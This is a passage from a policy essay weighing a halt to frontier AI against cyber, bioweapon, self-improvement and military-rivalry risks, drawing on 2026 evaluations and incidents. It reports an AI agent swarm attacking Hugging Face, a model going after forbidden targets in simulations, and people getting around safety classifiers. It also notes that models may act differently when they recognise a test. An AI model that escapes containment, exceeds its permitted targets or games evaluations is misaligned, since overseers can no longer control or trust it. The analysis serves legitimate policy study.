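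IGP's more substantial objections are political. Every major government and company would have to join a pause, each would gain by defecting, and inspection would expose participants' secrets to rivals. IGP expects research on verification to achieve little because the hard part is getting rival states to commit. It also warns that describing AI as a danger on this scale encourages the US government to treat it as a weapon, which strengthens security agencies and reduces individual freedom. As a precedent, it cites the US government's decades-long effort to keep strong encryption from civilians.

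These objections concern whether a pause could work and what governments would do with the powers it gave them. They would stand even if self-improvement were as dangerous as Anthropic fears, and they don't show that it is safe. IGP wrote in June, before METR's findings and the attack on Hugging Face, so its doubts about the premise need updating, though its doubts about governments may not.

### How self-improvement does on the five tests

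Self-improvement meets the stage test more clearly than almost any other AI risk, because it happens during research and internal use, where a rule about release would not affect it. Whether its harms would spread across countries depends on which dangers it brings closer. Dangers that would reach every country anyway would still do so, but with less warning.

The effect of any developers who continue depends on the two exponents. If λ exceeds β by enough to overcome the shortage of chips, a single developer that continues could leave everyone else behind, and a national halt would only determine which country that developer was in. If progress slows instead, a country that stops gains a modest delay. For now, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, have described the loop most openly. An American law could therefore slow much of the known activity without waiting for a treaty,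 for as long as the American lead lasts.

Measures narrower than a halt look more promising against this risk than against a superintelligence that nobody can control. Regulators could impose waiting periods or limit how much computing power a company gives to AI agents, and either measure would leave most AI research legal. Both would eventually have to apply worldwide, for the same reason a halt would, and both would fail if a single generation of AI were enough to end human control of AI development.

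Extra time would let people study today's models while law and safety research caught up. The evidence up to December 2026 is stronger for an international limit on full self-improvement, agreed before anyone can achieve it, than for an immediate halt to all frontier work. The case for an immediate halt would be stronger if Anthropic's rate of progress doubled again without a matching increase in staff and chips, since that would suggest AI was speeding up its own development.

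## Offensive cyber capability

Faster AI research brings AI-enabled cyberattacks sooner. Testers can measure a model's ability to carry out such attacks by giving it a computer network and seeing how far it gets. An attacker has to find a vulnerability (a software flaw that lets outsiders do things the owner never intended), write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw), and move from the first machine they break into to the data or controls they want. Defenders also look for vulnerabilities, and often write exploits to learn which ones are dangerous. Attackers most prize zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

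### Simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on short tasks that each isolate one skill, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to do this.

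Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI later recorded a third success for GPT-5.5 and tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. By December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder range.

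| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

A small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can greatly increase how often it completes a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to complete three attempts in ten, and a 98.4% chance to complete six in ten. A defender who makes each step slightly harder can also prevent many attacks from being completed.

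The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a tougher test with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

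Even this test was easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. OpenAI's safeguards were also off. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, because of a setup error, the models started further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login credentials. The result is good evidence that the models can work out a new route through a hardened network, but weak evidence that they could break into one from outside or evade a watchful security team.

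Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British business networks on their own. Many real networks are less secure than the simulated one used in the test.

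### How fast the capability grows

AISI also estimates models' cyber time horizons. A model's horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes with 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is growth of 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend.

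AISI can no longer measure the best models well this way. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. AISI sets this limit for every model so that it can compare models across years. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The estimate of 4.7 months is more robust, since leaving out any one model still gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0, but it applies to short, self-contained tasks on undefended targets.

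### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI sorts its models by the harm they could do under a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework. A model at the High level for cybersecurity can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or can give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in February 2026. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

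- it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. In tests led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

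OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, although it had little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that delayed the release. AISI's results with Zero Energy independently support the second condition, within the limits of the simulation. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical classification requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, but does not by itself stop development. OpenAI decided within weeks that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

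### Attacks already under way

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which hackers used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports that people still chose the targets and stepped in at a few points in each attempt, and that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model sometimes hallucinated passwords.

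Attackers have since turned to cheaper models that nobody supervises. ARTEX, a free tool published in July 2026 for authorised security testing, connects AI agents to whichever language model the user chooses. The FBI warned in November that criminals had used it worldwide since at least August, and had sometimes gone from first targeting a system to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Chinese models were the most common choice, especially the inexpensive DeepSeek Flash family, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. In one campaign, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

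The figure of more than 2,250 victims in another campaign refers to customer accounts where the attackers tried to sign in, not the accounts they entered, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. US officials also believe that hackers used ARTEX to breach an unclassified system shared by American spy agencies, according to WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026).

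ARTEX is awkward evidence for supporters of a halt. It shows that AI already makes real attacks faster and easier, but its users mostly relied on models well behind the frontier. Stopping the next frontier model would have prevented none of these attacks. The tool's author withdrew it in October, but this could not stop the attacks because others had already copied it.

### Restricting who can use a model

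Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at finding vulnerabilities for a general release. It gave access to roughly 200 vetted partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their software first. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* describes Fable 5 as the more advanced Mythos 5 with added classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model.

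Three days later, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, after officials learned of a way around the classifiers. Anthropic called the workaround narrow and said other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality at scale, so it disabled both models for everyone for several weeks. It argued that the government's standard, if applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

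The directive followed reports that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified American systems. A US official confirmed this to reporters, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim on 11 June, that the model had needed only hours to get into nearly every classified American system. He said he had heard this from the head of the National Security Agency, which declined to comment. The official's confirmation that the model found flaws during a test does not establish that it broke in, so Warner's claim remains unconfirmed. In both accounts, the government learned of the weaknesses by using the model on its own systems.

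The directive also kept the model from people who would have used it for defence. The Associated Press reports that more than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the administration to lift the directive, arguing that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws and that defenders needed the best tools. AISI, which tests such models for the British government, also lost access. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* quotes former FBI official Cynthia Kaiser as saying that hackers were already buying American identities to get access to restricted models.

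OpenAI restricts Astra by feature rather than by customers' nationality. Ordinary users get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the full capability, and OpenAI plans to widen access for defenders later. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can keep trying, though OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors suspicious accounts more closely. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards can also block legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security.

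Each of these measures applies to one company or one country, and most restrict release and access. The US review of new models before release is voluntary. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for a stricter national system like the one for aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo independent testing, and the government could block the deployment of a dangerous one. He adds that harsher measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble material for nuclear weapons. The main restriction on training has been OpenAI's own decision to pause some of it for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and to hold back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

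### The open-weight lag

Access limits work only while nobody else offers an equally capable model without them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where no company can refuse a request or close an account. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run. Using a lag of 4 to 6 months, Haigh expects open models to match Astra during 2027.

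The lag is an average over tests, and a new model can fall well short of the frontier on the hardest work. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, before its weights became public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the most recent frontier models. Yet it set a record for open-weight models and helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

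Thieves could end the lag at once by stealing a closed model's weights. The Financial Times reported in December that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remained vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers. Its report apparently drew on research by the RAND Corporation, a policy institute. Anthropic replied that RAND had assessed it without access to its systems, according to *China-linked hackers behind AI-powered breaches at US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

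### The race to patch

Suppose vetted defenders use a restricted model to find a flaw on day 0, and attackers can find the same flaw only when an open-weight model catches up. If the software's maker needs F days to write and test a fix, a customer needs P days to install it, and the open-weight lag is L days, then:

days exposed = F + P − L, or zero if the result is negative

In the table, both the 30 days allowed for writing the fix and the installation times are assumptions. The lags come from AISI's ranges, converted at 30 days to a month.

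| Customer | Fix in place | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 10 months, the longest in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs in 2 days | Day 32 | 88 days to spare | 148 days to spare | 268 days to spare |
| Installs in 2 months | Day 90 | 30 days to spare | 90 days to spare | 210 days to spare |
| Installs in 6 months | Day 210 | 90 days exposed | 30 days exposed | 90 days to spare |
| Cannot update | Never | Exposed from day 120 | Exposed from day 180 | Exposed from day 300 |

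If day 0 was 1 September 2026, when OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the four-month lag ends on 30 December 2026 and the six-month lag on 28 February 2027. A few months is enough for customers who update promptly. Customers who take half a year used to have a comfortable margin, but the lag has narrowed since 2025, and they now face a period of danger.

However, the calculation understates the risk to customers who are slow to install fixes. When a maker publishes a fix, it also reveals that there was a flaw, and attackers can use models they already have to exploit it. A customer who takes two months to install the fix is then exposed from day 30 for up to 60 days, even though the open-weight lag hasn't ended. This is one reason for the NCSC's advice to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", which Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive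 Capabilities* reports. A head start gives makers time to find and repair flaws in secret, but it helps organisations much less if they don't install the repairs.

### What a halt would do for each side

A halt would let software makers work through the flaws that today's models can find, leaving fewer for attackers to discover with those models. If frontier progress continues, each new generation of models may uncover flaws that the last one missed, and makers will have to start again. The extra time would help hospitals, water companies and others with old equipment that takes years to replace.

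But defenders would also lose their lead. Followers could still catch up with the present frontier during a halt, and at the current lag open-weight models would do so in 4 to 7 months. Attackers and vetted defenders would then have equally good models, whereas continued progress with restricted access keeps defenders some months ahead. To preserve that lead during a halt, governments would have to forbid followers to train up to the frontier, or forbid anyone to publish weights above a certain level of cyber capability, a rule that countries could agree on without a halt.

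A halt on training would also not stop attackers from improving the software around existing models, as happened with ARTEX. Nor would it restrict better tools, larger budgets or a human guide, which AISI expects would raise the results of the models it has tested.

Whether defenders gain more from a pause or from a better model depends on whether their main difficulty is finding flaws or fixing them. Mythos Preview found thousands of real vulnerabilities, including 271 in a single version of the Firefox browser and one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. If defenders mainly struggle to find such flaws, a better model helps them and a halt would delay that help. If they struggle to repair the flaws and get the repairs installed, a better model adds to their backlog, and extra time becomes more useful. The NCSC's emphasis on speed and neglected equipment suggests that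 installation is now the bigger difficulty for many organisations. But Haigh also says that none of his advice is new, and organisations that ignored it for years may not use an extra year any better unless regulators or insurers make them.

### Attacks by people and attacks by AI

The five tests give different results for human-directed attacks and for attacks that an AI begins on its own. Human-directed attacks cross borders easily, but a country can protect itself from cyberattacks better than from a pandemic, since a bank that has repaired its systems is safer whatever foreign governments do. A single open-weight release can supply attackers everywhere, so a national halt in the United States would leave the danger in place if Chinese developers kept improving and publishing their models. Rules about publishing weights are therefore a problem for all countries with capable developers.

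The stage and narrower-remedies tests count against a halt here. A hacker needs access to a model, so release controls, identity checks, classifiers and security for the weights can all address the danger after training. None is reliable alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025. These measures can still delay attackers while defenders make repairs, and the damage seen so far has been repairable. On the evidence up to December 2026, human-directed attacks justify much faster patching and international limits on releasing the most capable models, but not a halt to all frontier training.

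An AI could start an attack on its own, without a customer using it and before its developer releases it. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), which describes risks from developing and testing models internally. Such an attack would be a loss of control, and the AI's cyber capability would determine how much harm it could do. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

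This is a conjecture, and Amodei gives no calculation for the date or the cost. AISI's tests lend some support to the idea of AI that spreads itself, as success rates on tasks needed for self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But when AISI published those results in December 2025, it considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence that any had spontaneously tried to replicate. The tests are also too old to cover Astra. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would be enormous, but far below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. The estimate therefore supports a worldwide halt mainly if one also accepts Amodei's worry that the damage would keep growing with capability.

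Developers have narrower remedies for this danger too, such as isolating tests from the internet, monitoring agents and training models to stay within their instructions. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack in a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The improvement is encouraging, but a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently on a real network. A short pause in training gave OpenAI time to strengthen its isolation and monitoring, and other developers could do the same without a worldwide halt. A longer, international halt would be worth its difficulties only if developers could not improve containment fast enough to hold more capable models.

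## Biological and chemical weapons

Unlike a hacked network, which a country can rebuild from backups, a disease can't be recalled once it is spreading. The fear of AI-assisted weapons rests on two separate claims. The first is that AI could let people without expert training make a known weapon, by explaining the science, planning the work and correcting their mistakes, which would put more people in a position to attack. The second is that AI could help experts make something worse than any existing weapon, which would make a single attack more damaging.

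A pandemic is the clearest case of a harm that crosses borders, because border controls delay it but do not keep it out. Suppose an outbreak abroad doubles every five days and a country turns away 90% of infected travellers. The number who enter falls to a tenth, but it returns to its original level once the outbreak has grown tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings, or about 17 days. Turning away 99% extends the delay to about 33 days.

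Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so the harm stays mostly near the place of attack, and an attacker needs large quantities to kill many people. AI can help design them. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* recalls that a drug-discovery system, when set to find toxic molecules instead, generated 40,000 in six hours. But an attacker would still have to make the chemicals, and police can watch for people who buy the ingredients. The argument for a worldwide halt therefore depends mainly on biological weapons, though the magazine notes that quite a few scientists think existing measures against those are enough.

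### What novices managed in a laboratory

AI models do well on written biology tests, but these tests are weak evidence of whether a beginner could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

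The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the results, they therefore pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

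For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is that novices with AI are 1.32 times as likely to succeed as those without it, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in every 1,000 novices would succeed without AI, about 87 would succeed with it, with a range from 46 to 155. The effect is modest at most, but this result isn't evidence that AI has no effect.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use a better model. A later analysis of the transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Better models would help beginners little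 if they had failed only because they lacked laboratory skill, but developers can correct wrong advice, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to models released since.

No comparable published trial appears to have used 2026 models. AISI's research up to the end of 2025 suggested a larger effect than Hong's trial did, at least according to Transformer's headline, which said AI was making dangerous lab work accessible to novices.

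### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for each of the two claims. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold.

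Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons, used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it looks more like a higher threshold, since a model could be very useful to a competent team well before it could replace those specialists.

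Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Zvi quotes the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams of experts had 16 hours to complete a research plan with the model's help, and one scenario involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their estimate for work produced with the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model exaggerated how original its ideas were. Zvi agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed it, which is a serious gap in a threshold meant to trigger action.

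Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes an "if-then" principle under which the company adds stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Reaching that level does not commit Anthropic to stop training.

In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. One case involved a foreign military laboratory, according to Barmann (2026) in *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*. These cases show that monitoring catches some people, but not how many it misses or how much Claude had helped before Anthropic stepped in.

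### Barriers short of a halt

An attacker needs knowledge, materials, a working laboratory and enough time to work undetected, and governments can interfere with each. Suppose three independent barriers each stop 70% of attempts, so 2.7% get past all three. If AI removes one barrier, 9% get through. If governments then strengthen one of the remaining two to stop 90%, the share falls to 3%. Real barriers are not fully independent, because an attacker who is skilled or has a good AI adviser is more likely to defeat several. Even so, governments can make up for easier access to knowledge by tightening control over one of the other requirements.

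| Measure | Can one country act alone? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on closed models | Yes, for companies under its law | Users find ways around them; foreign models |
| Screening of DNA orders | Partly | Suppliers abroad; designs the software doesn't recognise |
| Limits on biological training data | Only for its own developers | Users can add the data later |
| Controls on open-weight release | No | One release reaches everyone |
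| Vaccines and disease surveillance | Yes, though sharing helps | Slow to build; may not fit a new disease |

Anthropic's public model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, but vetted scientists can apply to use the less restricted Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The blocks also hinder legitimate scientists. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

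Ordinary mistakes can also defeat a safeguard. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic left its weapons classifiers off for contractors over 11 months.

**Screening of DNA orders.** Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from specialist companies or make it on a benchtop machine. Screening means checking who the customer is and whether the sequence resembles anything dangerous. On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening compulsory for federally funded life scientists, who may now buy only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's terms. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, suppliers must report flagged orders, and violators can lose federal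 funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The new US rules on synthetic DNA don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which is a large gap in a measure against lone attackers. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. Existing benchtop machines are also exempt, and the agency that must set the standards has no assured budget for the work, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

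Screening software also has to improve. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* cites Microsoft-led research in which AI-designed variants of proteins of concern got past suppliers' screening.

Screening needs other countries' cooperation because customers can order from abroad, but it may not need a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their access to the American market. Sentinel Bio, which also helped fund Hong's trial, aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% refers to suppliers that screen, only about 72% of all suppliers would stop a dangerous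 order even if both targets were met. The group therefore also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax.

**Training data and open weights.** Developers can exclude hazardous biological information from a model's training data, so that users can extract less of it even if they remove the model's safeguards. This is most useful for open-weight models, but a user with the right data could train the model further, and a developer in another country might include the information from the start. Limits on data and on release therefore need agreement among all the countries whose developers publish capable models.

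Vaccines and surveillance also work against natural diseases, and a country benefits from them even if no other country acts. Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October with £100 million of public money. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in credits for their models, and that a further £65 million will go to surveillance and medical countermeasures.

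States are harder to stop than individuals because they can train their own scientists and make their own materials. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a RAND analysis, which concludes that governments mostly have to deter state bioweapons programmes. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids these programmes, but it has no inspectorate to verify compliance.

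### What a halt would add

The harm from biological weapons can spread across borders, more clearly than the harm from any other form of misuse. A national halt would not prevent this, because an attacker could still use a model from a country where development continued.

The stage test weighs against a halt, because training a model infects nobody. A person still has to get access to the model, obtain materials and do the laboratory work. An AI might one day start a weapons project without being asked, but there is no public evidence that any agent has done so, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. Such a project would be a case of lost control, and the arguments about whether anyone could contain such a system would apply.

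A halt would also come late for the risk in the first claim. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought had probably crossed CB-1, appeared in April 2026. If open-weight models trail in biology by the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for cyber skills, open-weight models equivalent to Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November. The lag may well be longer in biology, but a halt would not stop followers from catching up with Mythos Preview. A halt would do more about the risk in the second claim, because no Anthropic model has yet reached CB-2.

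Even for biological weapons, a halt to frontier AI development might miss the systems that matter. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used specialised models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. Such models can be small compared with a frontier model, so a limit on the largest training runs would not affect them.

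The best argument for a halt is that no barrier stops every attempt, and a single failure could kill millions. A one-year halt from December 2026 would last until the American screening rules were fully in force and would give vaccine makers time to prepare. But governments can do this work while AI development continues, and they could have required screening years ago. A halt would also deny vaccine researchers better models. On the evidence up to December 2026, the danger justifies universal screening and international limits on releasing models with dangerous biological skills, but not a halt to all frontier training.

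That would change if testers found that users could reliably remove the safeguards from open-weight models able to design novel agents, and that screening couldn't recognise the designs. Stolen weights would then be as dangerous as published ones, and countries would have good reason to ban training such models. Whether they would have to halt all frontier training depends on where the ability came from. If it came from specialised biological data, they could restrict that data and the models trained on it. If general models could work out the same designs from ordinary textbooks, only a limit on general capability would be enough.

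## Military rivalry, concentrated power and job losses

Some people want a halt because they fear AI that works exactly as its owners intend. A government could use it to defeat its rivals, a company or ruler to escape every check on their power, and employers to replace workers.

### Why a rival's AI could provoke an attack

Nuclear-armed states avoid war with each other largely because neither can destroy all the other's weapons before the other fires back. An AI that could find hidden submarines, disable command networks or design a working missile shield might end that protection and give its owner a decisive advantage, with which it could dictate terms. Such an advantage may never exist, because AI would have to defeat weapons designed to survive a surprise attack and improve too quickly for rivals to respond.

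Governments may act on the fear anyway. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn of an all-out race driven by the belief that whoever builds human-level AI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believes this has reason to cut back on testing and, if it falls behind, to attack its rival's data centres while it still can. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that the rival's project will leave it defenceless, and a 5% chance that a limited strike on the project will lead to nuclear war. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, striking looks safer than waiting. It would have to decide before the rival finished, without knowing whether the project would work.

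### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the same fear could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect major powers to sabotage any rival's project that they see approaching superintelligence. If every government knows this, they argue, each will hold back from the most threatening work. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

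A state would start by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and use missiles only as a last resort. The three men say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. MAIM would still come close to halting the development of superintelligence, but through threats instead of a treaty.

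Critics doubt that the threats would work as intended. Each state would have to know how far its rivals had got, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the plan's designers admit. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot detect a better training method, and Anthropic's recent acceleration came from models that the public had not seen. A state could miss a breakthrough and act too late, or wrongly suspect one and attack a harmless project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the plan also assumes there is a recognisable level of progress at which sabotage would still prevent smarter-than-human AI.

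The balance could also break down as projects became better protected. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that if developers made their systems very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security against thieves and terrorists would therefore weaken MAIM. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers, stability also requires each side to have enough ability to sabotage the other. If only one side had it, that side could stop its rival and carry on with its own project.

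Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threats "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because a rival could regard the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. Governments may see it that way, but that doesn't make the arrangement safer, because two governments that both believe they are defending themselves can still start a war.

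Other RAND researchers would rather reduce the fear, since a country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to race or to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand a rival's success or an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance as well as resilience.

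### When each side would stop if the other did

Opponents of a halt often say that every country will race whatever the others do. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, even though both would be better off if both stopped. In an assurance game, each side prefers to stop if the other stops, and races only if it expects the other to race.

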